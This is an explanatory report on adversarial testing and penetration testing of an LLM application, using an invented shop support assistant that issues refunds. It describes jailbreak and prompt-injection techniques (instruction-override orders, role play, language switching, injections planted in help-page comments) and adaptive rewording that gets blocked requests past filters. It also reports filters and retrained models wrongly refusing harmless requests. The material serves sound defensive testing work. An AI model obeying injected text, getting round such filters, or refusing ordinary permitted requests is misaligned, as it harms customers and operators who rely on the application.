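# Testing the defences of an LLM application: adversarial testing during development and the formal penetration test

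## The application, its defences and the two kinds of test

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Businesses that offer a model to customers usually put software around it that supplies instructions, looks up documents, carries out actions, and screens inputs and outputs. The model and this software together make up an LLM application. Question-answering systems, summarisation tools and copywriting assistants are all LLM applications under the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

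The protective parts of the surrounding software are called module-level defences. Examples are a filter on incoming messages and a check on who may see which record. Developers attack these defences while they build them. Later, a separate team may attack the finished application under a written agreement. In both activities people try to make the application misbehave, but the two cover different things and produce different records.

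This report uses one invented example throughout. An online shop runs a support assistant on its website. Logged-in customers type into a chat box, and the assistant can read the shop's help pages and the order records of the customer it is talking to. It can also issue refunds of up to £100. Larger refunds go to a member of staff.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer writes that a £40 kettle arrived cracked and asks for the money back.

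The message first reaches the input filter, which screens what users type before the model receives it. The shop wants the filter to stop recognisable attack wording and data that should not enter the system, such as a card number pasted into the chat. A filter can be a list of fixed text patterns, a trained classifier, or a second LLM with written criteria. A classifier gives each message a score and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more messages from honest customers who write oddly.

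The kettle complaint passes, and the application now assembles the text that the model will receive. This text begins with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. The shop's instructions set a polite tone, confine the assistant to shop business, and tell it to refund only damaged or missing goods. They may be enough with ordinary customers, but the system prompt is only more text for the model to process, and nothing compels the model to obey it. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, states in *AI security testing* that once an attacker injects instructions, nothing enforces a control that exists only in the system prompt. The system prompt is also an unsafe place for secrets. SC Media, in an article produced with OWASP's generative AI project, relays advice to assume that outsiders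 can discover everything in the model's hidden input, and to keep passwords and access tokens out of it.

The application then retrieves documents or records to place in the model's input, a step often called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It searches the help pages for the returns policy and looks up the kettle order. The defence at this step is access control. The retrieval code itself has to ensure that the search returns only records that belong to the logged-in customer. OWASP considers it a failure if the retriever returns a forbidden record, even if the model does not use it, because the data has already crossed the access boundary.

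The model then produces either a reply or a tool call, which is a request for other software to carry out an action. Model developers train their models to refuse some kinds of request. That training is a defence too, but it is general and does not cover this shop's refund policy. The model's output also varies from run to run, so an attack that fails once may work later even if nothing has changed.

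For the kettle, the model writes a tool call naming the order and the sum of £40. Before any money moves, the permission check, which is ordinary program code, establishes whether the order belongs to this customer, whether the sum is within both the price paid and the £100 limit, and whether the shop has already refunded the order. The check is there in case somebody has fooled the model. Dave Hayes of the identity-software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that permissions can be deterministic even though the model is probabilistic. IMDA includes the checking of tool calls in output filtering, but it is clearer to treat them separately, since checking tool calls controls actions while output filtering controls words.

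Finally, the output filter screens the reply for personal data and for harmful or misleading content before the customer sees it. On a web page, the reply's format matters as well as its wording. If the reply contains the address of an image on an outside server, the customer's browser may load the image automatically and send that server any data in the address. The kettle reply contains nothing like this, and the customer reads that £40 is on its way.

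### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is user input that gets the model to do something its developer or operator forbids. For example, a customer jailbreaks the assistant if they get it to write abusive text or promise a refund that the policy doesn't allow.

IMDA divides an attacking message into a technique (the manner of asking) and a goal (the harm the attacker wants). The division is useful because the same goal can fail under one technique and succeed under another. In IMDA's illustration, a bank's assistant refuses a plain request for a client's card number and gives way when the request comes from a supposed branch manager with an emergency. Other techniques in IMDA's catalogue include:

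- orders to disregard earlier instructions
- encoded or deliberately misspelt text
- role play and fictional settings
- gradual escalation over many turns
- long irrelevant passages with the real request buried at the end
- a switch into a language that the filters handle badly

The last of these has occurred in a working product. IMDA describes a test by Vulcan, a security testing platform, of a manufacturer's internal chatbot, in which guardrails that passed in English failed in Chinese. Role play was the most effective technique. IMDA gives no rates for either result, so the case does not show how wide such gaps are.

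Prompt injection is attacker's text that the model follows as an instruction. It is possible because an LLM receives the operator's instructions, the customer's message and the retrieved documents as one stretch of text, the context window, with no firm line between commands and material to read. Databases had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers largely solved it with the parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's values separately so that a value cannot become a command. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that LLMs have no equivalent, and that every mitigation therefore lowers the probability of injection without bringing it to zero. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list of LLM risks, said in the same article that three years earlier the problem had seemed comparable to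 SQL injection, something a careful team could mostly avoid, but that he now considers that view mistaken.

In a direct injection, the attacker types into the chat box, while in an indirect injection the attacker's text arrives in a document, a web page or the result of a tool call. Suppose the shop allows comments under its help pages, and an attacker posts one containing instructions under the page on returns. When another customer later asks about returns, the application retrieves the page with its comments, and the model receives the attacker's instructions along with the shop's own text. The input filter misses them because it screens only what is typed into the chat box, and the customer may never learn what happened. For this reason, IMDA warns that controls against direct injection may not cover indirect injection.

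Direct and indirect attacks also differ in likelihood. OWASP advises testers to assume that attackers already know the published attacks, which makes a direct attempt likely wherever outsiders can enter text. The likelihood of an indirect attempt depends on whether an attacker can find a way to plant something in the data unnoticed. A shop that publishes comments without review makes this easy.

Authorities disagree about how jailbreaks and prompt injections relate. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* describes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the model disregards its safety protocols entirely. IMDA equates jailbreaks with direct injections. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats them as different techniques that people often confuse. According to SC Media, OWASP's 2023 description tied injection closely to jailbreaks, but by 2025 the description was broader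 and distinguished more clearly between direct and indirect injection.

Here, "jailbreak" means that a user gets the model to break a rule, and "prompt injection" means that the model follows an attacker's text as an instruction. Because a jailbreak is a result and prompt injection is a method, one message can be both. The comment under the help page is a prompt injection but not a jailbreak, because the user asked for nothing forbidden. OWASP also counts accidental input by an innocent user as direct prompt injection, but this report uses the term only when there is an attacker.

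### A shared list of risks

Jailbreaks and injections are ways to attack an application. For the wider range of things that can go wrong, many teams start from OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications. Its third version appeared in August 2026, and OWASP (2026) reported more than 10,000 downloads within 48 hours. The 2026 and 2025 ranks below come from Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a commentary by a vendor of application security tools. The shop examples are invented.

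| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | How it might look in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | A comment under a help page steers the assistant |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | A reply contains another customer's address |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The refund tool can also delete orders, which the assistant never needs to do |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | The shop installs a model component that someone has tampered with |
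| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | An attacker slips false examples into the training data |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | One crafted message sets off hundreds of costly operations |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | The assistant invents a returns policy |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | A customer extracts the description of the refund tool |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The search index fails to keep customers' records apart |
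| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | The chat page loads an outside image named in a reply |

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgment alone. For 2026 the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. ReversingLabs reported that 6,639 of them, about 86 per cent, had enough detail for OWASP's classifiers to sort. Practitioners' votes still make up three-quarters of each ranking and the incidents one-quarter. The project leaders chose this weighting so that one noisy year of data could shift an entry without overturning the judgment of hundreds of practitioners.

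The practitioner vote and the incident record agree closely on sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but on incidents alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That is plausible, but the incident count can't confirm it. The count would be just as low if attackers rarely tried injection, or if leaks that began with an injected instruction were recorded only as leaks. Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, while the incident record placed it near the top. Because the vote was weighted so heavily, misinformation rose only from ninth to seventh.

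A tester can use the list to check whether a plan has left out a whole class of failure. The ranks are less useful for a single product. Prompt injection ranks first, but that does not give the probability that it would succeed against this shop's assistant, and a shop that does no fine-tuning of its own may have little to examine under the fifth heading. Invicti notes that the list covers the model as a component inside an application, while a separate OWASP list, first published in December 2025, covers agents, systems whose model acts through tools and keeps memory between sessions. The support assistant's testers need both lists because it issues refunds.

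OWASP's main advice in the 2026 edition is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that little breaks when someone does fool it. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disagreed with this emphasis, arguing to ReversingLabs that limiting an AI system's freedom to act also limits its ability to find and repair its own security gaps. He may be right about systems that maintain software, but his argument does not seem to apply to a refund limit, because the assistant repairs nothing and raising the limit to £10,000 would only increase what a successful attacker could take.

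### Build-time testing and the formal penetration test

In build-time testing, the people who build a defence informally attack it. For example, the developer of the shop's input filter spends an afternoon trying to get forbidden messages past it, changes the filter, and tries again. Developers usually target one defence, though they may also attack the assembled application (the next section explains this difference between component and output testing). They keep testing for as long as the defence keeps changing. They have nearly complete freedom in how they test. They can read the code, switch off other defences to isolate the one they care about, and drop a line of attack when they lose interest. They often leave little record beyond some notes and a few repaired faults, though a well-run team also keeps regression tests, which are stored attacks that it reruns after each change to see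 whether an old failure has returned.

A formal penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attack on a defined system that follows a stated method and ends in a written report. A team from another department or firm carries it out, normally once the application is complete enough to go unchanged for a week or two. The team tests the shop's whole assistant, including the refund service, the order database and the log-in system if the agreement covers them. The testers may combine weaknesses in ways that no single developer had considered. They have less freedom than the developers in one respect, because written rules of engagement fix what they may attack, how, when, and when they must stop. They work in phases, from reconnaissance to reporting. The report sets out findings, each describing a weakness with its evidence, consequence, severity and recommended repair, so that someone who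 took no part in the test can act on it.

Both kinds of tester may use the same tools and even the same attacks, and using an outside tester does not by itself make the work a penetration test. IMDA describes how Prism Eval, a firm that specialises in adversarial testing, examined AskMax, the customer chatbot of Singapore's Changi Airport. Its tool wrote attacking prompts, scored the replies with an LLM acting as judge, and refined the prompts in response, which made the attacks adaptive. The testers were also independent, but all six priority categories concerned what the chatbot might write, such as hate and misinformation. An equivalent exercise at the shop could find every possible abusive reply and never test the code that approves refunds. IMDA calls adversarial prompt testing necessary but insufficient for security, and names penetration testing among the practices that should accompany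 it.

### The same words for different tests

Little of this vocabulary is standard. OWASP's AI Exchange, the project behind *AI security testing*, begins by dividing the field into conventional security testing, which it equates with penetration testing, model performance validation, and AI security testing, which simulates attacks on the model. It then sets penetration testing aside as a subject that other publications already cover. Further down the same page, though, OWASP gives a scope for penetration tests of AI agents in four layers:

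- the model's reasoning, including prompt injection
- the execution of tools, including attempts to bypass validation or alter a call's parameters
- infrastructure, such as gateways, credentials and logs
- messages between agents

The first layer is what the opening division had assigned to AI security testing. A five-layer scope for retrieval systems, which runs from document import to the generated answer, does the same. The inconsistency is understandable, since an attack on the shop might begin with a comment under a help page and end at a badly configured refund service. It makes no sense to stop the testers halfway because the second half belongs to another discipline. OWASP recommends combining the two kinds of test.

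Sources define "red teaming" differently. The term broadly means adversarial probing of a system, but IMDA restricts it to content red teaming, which examines what the application writes and includes harmless probing by people imitating ordinary users. IMDA notes that cybersecurity red teaming usually covers much more of the technology. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) applies the term to the model, its implementation, the infrastructure and behaviour at run time, so a red team following it would have to examine servers that fall outside IMDA's definition.

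The terms "penetration test" and "red teaming" are not used consistently. OWASP's page on agents tends to treat a penetration test as a structured exercise with layers to cover, and red teaming as an open-ended one in which the team pursues an adversarial objective across sessions by whatever path works. Commercial usage does not always follow this distinction. Thompson's *Evolving red teaming for AI environments* presents a service from X-Force Red, IBM's security testing group, as red teaming, even though the service covers four set areas (the application, the AI platform, the development pipeline and the model) and its team includes application penetration testers. Someone buying a test or reading its report therefore has to check the scope, because the title gives little indication of what the test covers.

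In the sections below, "formal penetration test" means a test with an agreement, a method and a written report, whether it looks for ordinary software weaknesses, LLM-specific ones or both. "Build-time testing" means the builders' own attacks, however sophisticated. "Red teaming" appears only where a source uses it, with that source's meaning.

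## Testing a defence while building it

Build-time testing is a loop, and a developer may go round it several times in an afternoon:

1. Write down what the defence must stop and what it must let through.
2. Confirm that it works on ordinary input.
3. Attack it.
4. Sort the failures by cause.
5. Repair the causes.
6. Store each failure as a regression test.
7. Attack again, using attacks that played no part in the repair.

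A developer who only attacks and repairs a defence can end up with a filter that scores very well but protects the shop no better than before, as happens in the worked example below. All the counts for the shop are invented.

### Stating the job and checking ordinary input

The requirement "The filter must block attacks" is too vague to test, because it leaves open whether a customer who asks out of curiosity what instructions the assistant has been given is attacking it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out that two engineers can read the same specification and interpret differently how the AI should handle an edge case, and that writing the tests early resolves the ambiguity.

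For the shop, the developer writes that the input filter must block messages that try to replace the assistant's instructions or that contain a full card number. It must allow misspelled messages, passages that customers paste from the shop's own emails, and complaints, however rude. The developer also writes that comments under the help pages never reach the filter, so an injection planted there should not count as a failure of this filter.

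The developer next tests the defence with ordinary input. OWASP advises testers to confirm that a control works under normal conditions before they attack it, because otherwise they can't distinguish a control that fails under attack from one that never worked. Suppose the shop's programmers forgot to connect the filter to the mobile version of the chat. Every attack sent from a phone would get through, and the developer might spend a day improving a classifier that had never received the messages.

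In the same step, the team measures false refusals, which are legitimate requests that the defence wrongly turns away. An application can look safe because it refuses most of what people ask. IMDA therefore recommends testing with a small set of legitimate prompts that reflect real use and reporting the false refusal rate beside the safety score. Its rule of thumb for test sets in general is at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Real messages are better than made-up ones where the team can get them. When the testing firm AIDX examined a public health chatbot run by Synapxe, Singapore's health technology agency, it found that the tests had to include realistic user behaviour as well as synthetic prompts.

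Even a low rate of false refusals can affect many customers, because honest customers vastly outnumber attackers. If the shop receives 5,000 messages a day and ten of them are attacks, a filter that wrongly refuses 2 per cent of customers turns away about 100 people a day to stop at most ten attacks. A refusal by the filter is also harder for customers to get round than a refusal by the model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for filters that detect prompt injection, note that a customer can sometimes rephrase after a model refuses, or the model may work out what they meant, whereas a message blocked by the filter never reaches the model.

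### Component testing and output testing

IMDA distinguishes two ways to look for faults, output testing and component testing. In output testing, the tester sends a message to the finished assistant and judges the response without looking inside the application. Component testing examines one part of the application, such as the filter or the retrieval code.

An application needs both output tests and component tests, because a correct output can hide a fault. Suppose a customer asks the assistant about a stranger's order and it declines to answer. The output test passes, but a component test might show that the retrieval code fetched the stranger's record anyway. The model didn't use the record this time, but it might if the request were worded slightly differently.

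IMDA's scheme includes two ways to test a component. In an isolation test, the developer runs the component on its own, as in a unit test. For the filter, this means feeding it messages with no model attached and recording which ones it blocks. In a removal test, which IMDA compares to what researchers call ablation, the developer runs the whole application with and without the component and compares the results.

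The two can give very different impressions of the same defence. Suppose the developer has 100 attack messages, and the filter blocks 62 of them when tested in isolation. The developer then sends all 100 to the whole assistant with the filter switched off, and 20 end in a reply or a refund that the shop forbids. With the filter on, 14 do. Only six of the 62 attacks that the filter blocks would have succeeded without it, because the model refused the other 56 by itself.

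Both figures are correct. The isolation test measures how well the filter recognises attacks, and the removal test measures how much it currently adds to this application. If the shop later moves to a cheaper model that refuses less, the filter may matter much more. A developer improving the filter will mostly want the isolation figure, because the model's own refusals would otherwise hide the effect of each change. Shire and Kim tested filters in isolation for much the same reason. They also make clear that whether an attack does harm once it gets past a filter depends on the model and the application behind it.

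A system prompt does nothing by itself, so the natural way to test it is to remove it. IMDA's method is to run the same test set with and without the prompt and compare how often the application discloses sensitive data. If disclosures rise when the prompt is present, the prompt may need a complete redesign. If disclosures fall only slightly, the prompt may need more examples or may not mention some types of data. If the assistant becomes unhelpful, the wording is too strict and should say explicitly what is safe to share.

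IMDA presents component testing mainly as a way to find out why an output test went badly, though it says the method is also useful when output tests go well. Builders usually have to test components first, because the filter exists before the rest of the assistant does, but they still need an output test later. For that test, OWASP advises sending attacks through the interface that customers' messages use in production, rather than directly to the model, so that the test includes every filter and check.

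### Defences decided by code and defences decided by a model

How much a test can establish depends on what makes the decision. The shop's permission check is ordinary program code, so it returns the same answer every time it gets the same request and order record. The developer can therefore write a list of cases and check each one.

OWASP recommends doing this without the model, by sending crafted tool calls straight to the code that checks them. If the developer tried the same cases through the chat box, the model might decline to write the tool call, and the check would never run. The developer would record a pass for code that nobody had tested. For refunds, the list might begin like this:

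| Tool call sent to the permission check | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Customer's own order, £40 paid, £40 requested | Pay |
| Customer's own order, £40 paid, £60 requested | Refuse |
| Another customer's order | Refuse |
| Own £150 order, £100 requested | Pay |
| Own £150 order, £100.01 requested | Send to staff |
| Own order, which the shop has already refunded in full | Refuse |
| Own order, a negative sum requested | Refuse |
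| Two identical requests at the same moment | Pay once |
| Own £150 order, £75 requested twice | The rule does not say |

The last row is the most useful because it reveals a gap in the rule before the developer has attacked anything. The shop's rule sets a limit of £100, but nobody has decided whether the limit applies to each request or to the whole order. If it applies to each request, an attacker who has fooled the model can take £150 in two steps.

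Developers can test retrieval rules in the same direct way. They query the search index with one customer's credentials and ask for another customer's records, and the index should return nothing. To make the result easy to check, they can plant an invented phrase in the second customer's record and search for it in whatever comes back. IMDA calls such markers canary phrases and warns that they can affect how the application behaves, so developers should use them sparingly. OWASP adds a check that deleting or restricting a document also removes it from the index and from any stored search results.

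Passing one of these cases is strong evidence that the defence handles that case, as long as the code stays the same, but it is not evidence about cases missing from the list. The case with two simultaneous requests is harder to test than the rest because the result may depend on timing, so the developer should repeat it many times.

Tests can only sample the behaviour of a system prompt, or of a filter that consists of a second LLM. Microsoft's *What is AI red teaming?*, which uses the term for adversarial probing of AI systems, suggests repeating the exercise because a model's output varies from run to run. A single refusal is weak evidence that a defence works, since an attack that succeeds one time in ten will probably fail the one time a developer tries it.

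A second reason for sampling applies even to filters that give the same answer for the same message every time, as fixed text patterns do and trained classifiers normally do. Customers and attackers can word a message in endlessly many ways, so a developer can only estimate how many attacks a filter will stop, even after proving that a pattern matches the text it was written to match.

### A worked example: the shop's input filter

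Version A of the filter is a classifier that blocks any message scoring 0.80 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer has a working set of 100 attacks and 200 legitimate customer messages. A colleague keeps a separate held-out set of 60 attacks and 200 legitimate messages, which the developer does not look at.

On the working set, version A blocks 62 attacks and wrongly refuses four customers. Before sorting the 38 misses, the developer reads a few to check that the test is sound. IMDA describes how an application can get a very low score because the LLM judging its replies is faulty, so it advises starting small. The developer also sets aside any failure the shop will accept. OWASP suggests keeping these for later, since the shop's tolerance for risk may change.

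For the rest, the developer looks up the score the classifier gave each message. IMDA uses this score to distinguish two causes. Of the 38 misses, 23 scored below 0.20. The classifier did not detect these as attacks, and no sensible threshold would catch them. The other 15 scored between 0.60 and 0.80, so the classifier partly detected them, but the threshold was too high to catch them.

Lowering the threshold to 0.60 would catch those 15, but it would also raise the number of wrongly refused customers from four to 22 out of 200, or 11 per cent, which the developer decides is too many. To make version B, the developer instead adds fixed text patterns based on the wording of the missed attacks, and narrows any pattern that blocks one of the 200 legitimate messages until it no longer does.

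The colleague then runs both versions on the held-out set:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Working set: attacks blocked, of 100 | 62 | 97 |
| Working set: customers refused, of 200 | 4 | 4 |
| Held-out set: attacks blocked, of 60 | 33 | 34 |
| Held-out set: customers refused, of 200 | 5 | 19 |

The afternoon's work looks very successful only on the working set. On the held-out set, version B stops one more attack in 60 and refuses almost four times as many customers. That is nearly as large a share as was refused at the lower threshold that the developer had rejected.

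Several of the missed attacks involved a customer posing as the store manager, so the developer added a pattern that blocks messages mentioning both the store manager and a refund. The pattern catches those attacks but misses the same trick when the attacker claims to be a regional director. It also blocks an honest customer whose local store manager told them to ask online for a refund. New detection patterns can be a reasonable repair for a filter, and IMDA lists them as one, but patterns copied from particular failures tend to catch little else.

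The developer had also unintentionally tuned against the legitimate messages by trimming each pattern until it passed the same 200. The low false refusal count therefore applied only to those 200, so the held-out set needs legitimate messages as well as attacks.

By now the developer has learned something from the held-out set, and will want to read the failures in it. That is fine, but those messages then join the working set and the colleague has to write new ones. For version C, the developer removes the patterns, adds a step that undoes misspellings and common encodings before the classifier scores the message, and retrains the classifier on a wider range of attacks and customer messages. On the new held-out set, version C blocks 45 of 60 attacks and refuses seven of 200 customers, while version B blocks 32 and refuses 18. On the original 100 attacks version C blocks only 88, so a team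 that looked only at the working set would have kept version B. (How far counts this small can be trusted is a matter of confidence intervals, which a later section covers.)

### Why real filters refuse honest customers

The shop's numbers are invented, but real detectors have the same problem. Shire and Kim tested seven detectors with thresholds fixed in advance. One scored above 0.98 on F1 when they tested it on held-out messages from its own dataset. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of blocked messages that really were attacks. The same detector blocked roughly a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects from outside sources.

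Shire and Kim tried every threshold on the three detectors they had trained themselves, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while wrongly blocking no more than 10 per cent of the outside prompts. They then retrained the detectors with extra harmless examples that looked like attacks. This almost eliminated wrongful blocking on the test prompts they had curated in a similar style, but left much of it in place on the outside prompts. The shop's developer had roughly the same result with the trimmed patterns. Shire and Kim chose the outside prompts to provoke mistakes, so the figure of a third is not an estimate for ordinary traffic. A shop that mostly receives questions about kettles should have considerably fewer messages wrongly blocked.

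Part of the explanation seems to be that filters learn to react to individual words. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), inserting a single word common in attacks raised refusal rates by 40 to 50 per cent, both in models retrained to resist attacks and in separate filters. Matched words without that association had no such effect. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports similar behaviour on 61 harmless samples. A defence called StruQ refused about 70 per cent of them, including technical documentation that explained how to ignore whitespace or override a default setting. Another, SecAlign, refused at most 6.7 per cent of samples that used such words in everyday contexts, but between 45 and 65 per cent when the text was also about security. With only 61 samples, these rates are rough, but the gap between SecAlign's results in the two contexts is too large to dismiss.

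This gives the shop's developer some specific messages to add to the legitimate set. One is "please ignore my last message, the parcel has turned up", which a customer might well write. Messages with two requests belong there too, since it is not unusual for a customer to ask where one order is and then how to return another. *Surface Heuristics* (title shortened) found that retrained models often refused the second of two harmless tasks because of its position, with refusal rates above 50 per cent in many cases, even though they handled the same task correctly on its own.

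### Choosing attacks to hold out

A held-out set is only useful if it differs from the working set in the way that future attacks will. Shuffling all the examples and setting some aside, as is usual, does not achieve this. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured the difference by training classifiers on the internal activity of language models, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 examples, and testing them in two ways. In the ordinary test, the held-out examples came from the same datasets as the training examples. The stricter test held out one whole dataset at a time.

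He reports the results as AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless message. Random guessing would score 0.5. For one representative model, AUC was 0.997 in the ordinary test and 0.912 in the strict one. Across datasets with their own official test splits, accuracy fell by 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points.

Fomin attributes this to the classifiers partly learning to recognise where an example came from. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, so a classifier could do well by detecting that a message was formatted like an email from a particular archive. A separate classifier could identify the source dataset 96.6 per cent of the time. The shop could easily make this mistake on a small scale. If the attacks come from a public list in tidy English and the legitimate messages come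 from customers typing on their phones, a filter can score well by blocking well-punctuated messages.

Developers can also test a defence with newly written attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared filter models on 1,300 published prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell by 57.2 percentage points on the new prompts, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's fell by only 6.5. Qwen3Guard-8B may have been trained on the published prompts or very similar ones, or the new prompts, which used professional framing, may have been a different and harder kind of attack. The comparison can't fully separate these explanations. Either way, a team that chose its filter using only the published prompts would not have known to expect the drop.

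The developer can also hold out an entire class of attack. *SoK* (2025), a review of filters meant to stop jailbreaks, tested LLM-based filters on 203 prompt injections and found that they caught some, but described this ability as "modest at best". The shop could keep all role-play attacks out of the working set, then check whether the filter recognises any of them.

In one case that IMDA describes, testers of a customer service chatbot used an LLM to turn 68 seed questions into 680 adversarial prompts, which they combined with ten attack techniques. This is a sensible way to get coverage with little effort. But if a developer splits such a collection at random, variants of the same question will end up in both the development and held-out sets, and the held-out score will be too high. It is safer to split the seed questions first and then generate the variants.

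The developer has to choose the threshold before running the held-out set. If the developer tries several thresholds on that set and keeps the best, the set becomes a working set. The developer also has to choose a new threshold after retraining. When Shire and Kim retrained one detector from different random starting points, the threshold that worked best on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

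### Turning failures into regression tests

Once the developer has fixed a failure, the attack that caused it should become a regression test. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) describes this process in two stages. In exploration, people or automated tools look for anything that breaks the rules, and the team sorts the successful attacks and turns selected ones into repeatable tests. In consolidation, the team adds these tests to its existing suites.

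The stored test needs an input, the conditions in which it runs, and a rule for deciding whether it has passed. The rule can be exact for the permission check, which passes if it sends a request for £100.01 to staff. The wording of the assistant's replies changes from run to run, so a test that compared them with a saved reply would fail constantly. Zhou instead tests for a broken constraint, such as a weakened refusal or a leaked identifier, and ignores differences in wording. Since the model's behaviour varies, the developer might run each stored attack ten times and treat any forbidden refund as a failure.

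Zhou recommends running the suite automatically whenever the team changes the model version, the prompt templates, the way the application ranks retrieved documents, or a large part of the document collection. Some of these changes don't touch the shop's own code, so a developer who reruns tests only after editing code will miss them. Unit tests for filters and other code are quick enough to run after every code change.

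After each repair, the developer should rerun the full set, not just the attack that prompted the repair. IMDA warns that fixing one class of failure by changing the system prompt may cause failures elsewhere. An assistant told to be suspicious of claims of urgency, for instance, may start to refuse customers whose fridge has broken down. The regression suite should therefore include the legitimate messages as well as the attacks.

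A regression suite tests attacks that the application has already been fixed to stop, so the application should pass all or nearly all of it. That score does not measure protection, and version B of the shop's filter could have passed such a suite while remaining weak. Teams should keep the regression score separate from the held-out score. Anthropic describes one product team that regularly runs two suites, one to measure quality and one to catch regressions.

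Zhou calls the suite "frozen", but also recommends adding newly discovered prompts to the policy tests because static tests become outdated. A team can do both by freezing the suite while it compares versions and adding new cases between comparisons. Otherwise, a lower score could mean either that the filter got worse or that the test got harder.

### Records worth keeping

Informal testing doesn't need a report, but a developer who keeps nothing will not be able to reproduce a failure a month later. Microsoft advises giving testers a place to record the date of each example and, where available, a unique identifier for the input and output, so that others can reproduce it. For the shop, a spreadsheet or a text file with these columns would be enough:

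- the date, an identifier, and the exact input and output
- the version of the model, system prompt and filter, with the threshold
- the number of attempts and the number that succeeded
- where the attack came from, and whether anyone has used it for tuning
- what the developer decided, including any failure that the shop chose to accept

People are most likely to omit the entry about tuning, and without it nobody can later tell which results came from attacks the filter's developer had already seen. Any change to a pass threshold also needs a recorded reason. IMDA accepts that a team may tighten or relax a threshold after looking at the failures, but it wants the evidence documented and says teams should not quietly move a threshold to pass.

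### How far the results reach

With these records, the developer can make some fairly strong claims. The permission check gives the right answer in every listed case. The failures the team found earlier have not returned in the current version. Version C blocked 45 of 60 attacks that its developer had not seen and refused seven of 200 customers, and version B did worse on the same messages. These results are enough to choose between the two filters, which is often the only decision the developer has to make that day. They do not show that version C stops 75 per cent of attacks in general, because the next attacker will not draw messages from the colleague's list.

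Testing mostly misses rare failures. If an assistant fails on one prompt in 10,000, and each prompt is an independent trial, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* prompts is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ. With 200 prompts this is about 2 per cent. IMDA states that detecting such a failure rate with 99.99 per cent confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts for each category of risk, but that appears to be too low. 10,000 prompts give only a 63 per cent chance of seeing a single failure, and 99.99 per cent would take about 92,000. A defence that relies on a model's decision can therefore pass a few hundred test prompts and still have a fault that would occur about every other day at the shop's 5,000 messages a day. This is a good reason to put the refund limit in code, where the developer can test the boundary directly.

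People who build a defence tend to overlook the same attacks when they test it. The shop's developer designed both the filter and its test set for customers who type in English, one message at a time. Shire and Kim acknowledge that their benchmark also contains only single messages in English. Having a colleague write the held-out attacks helps, but a colleague on the same team has probably sat in the same design meetings and may make the same assumptions.

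The colleague also wrote all 60 attacks before running any of them. A real attacker who sees that the filter has blocked a message rewords it and tries again. A fixed list of attacks, even a held-out one, can't measure how long the filter would last against someone who does that. Fomin cites work in which such adaptive attacks got past twelve recently published defences.

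## Why defences that pass their builders' tests often fail against adaptive attackers

Version C of the shop's input filter blocked 45 of 60 attacks that its developer had never seen. Suppose the colleague who wrote those attacks now rewords each blocked message up to ten times, checking the filter's response after every try and keeping the underlying request the same. This gets 38 of the 45 through (these counts are invented too). The other 15 had passed at the first attempt, so 53 of the 60 requests can get past a filter that appeared to stop three-quarters of them.

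Both tests used the same filter. The first test scored it on particular wordings, and the second on whether a patient person could find any wording that got each request past it. The 60 original messages are a static attack set (a list fixed in advance), and a score on such a set measures resistance to the messages on that list.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why many defences stop static attacks but not adaptive ones, which the attacker revises after watching what the application does. Most of the defences studied judge whether text resembles a known injection by its wording, structure or effect on a model. But the attacker controls that text and can change whatever the defence examines while still asking for the same thing. For example, a filter trained on injections phrased as commands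 may pass the same demand phrased as a note about what a team has agreed. The attacker can't change what the user asked for, so He, Wang and colleagues propose training models to check each action against the user's request instead.

### Feedback, knowledge and effort

An attacker gets feedback whenever the application responds. At the shop, this may be only whether the assistant answered or refused. A tester who can also see the classifier's score learns much more, because if a rewording lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.82, the tester can see that it helped even though it was still blocked.

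*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks as a loop with four steps. The attacker proposes candidate messages, scores how close each came to the goal, selects the most promising, and updates the method for producing the next batch. A person does this informally, and a program can repeat it hundreds of times.

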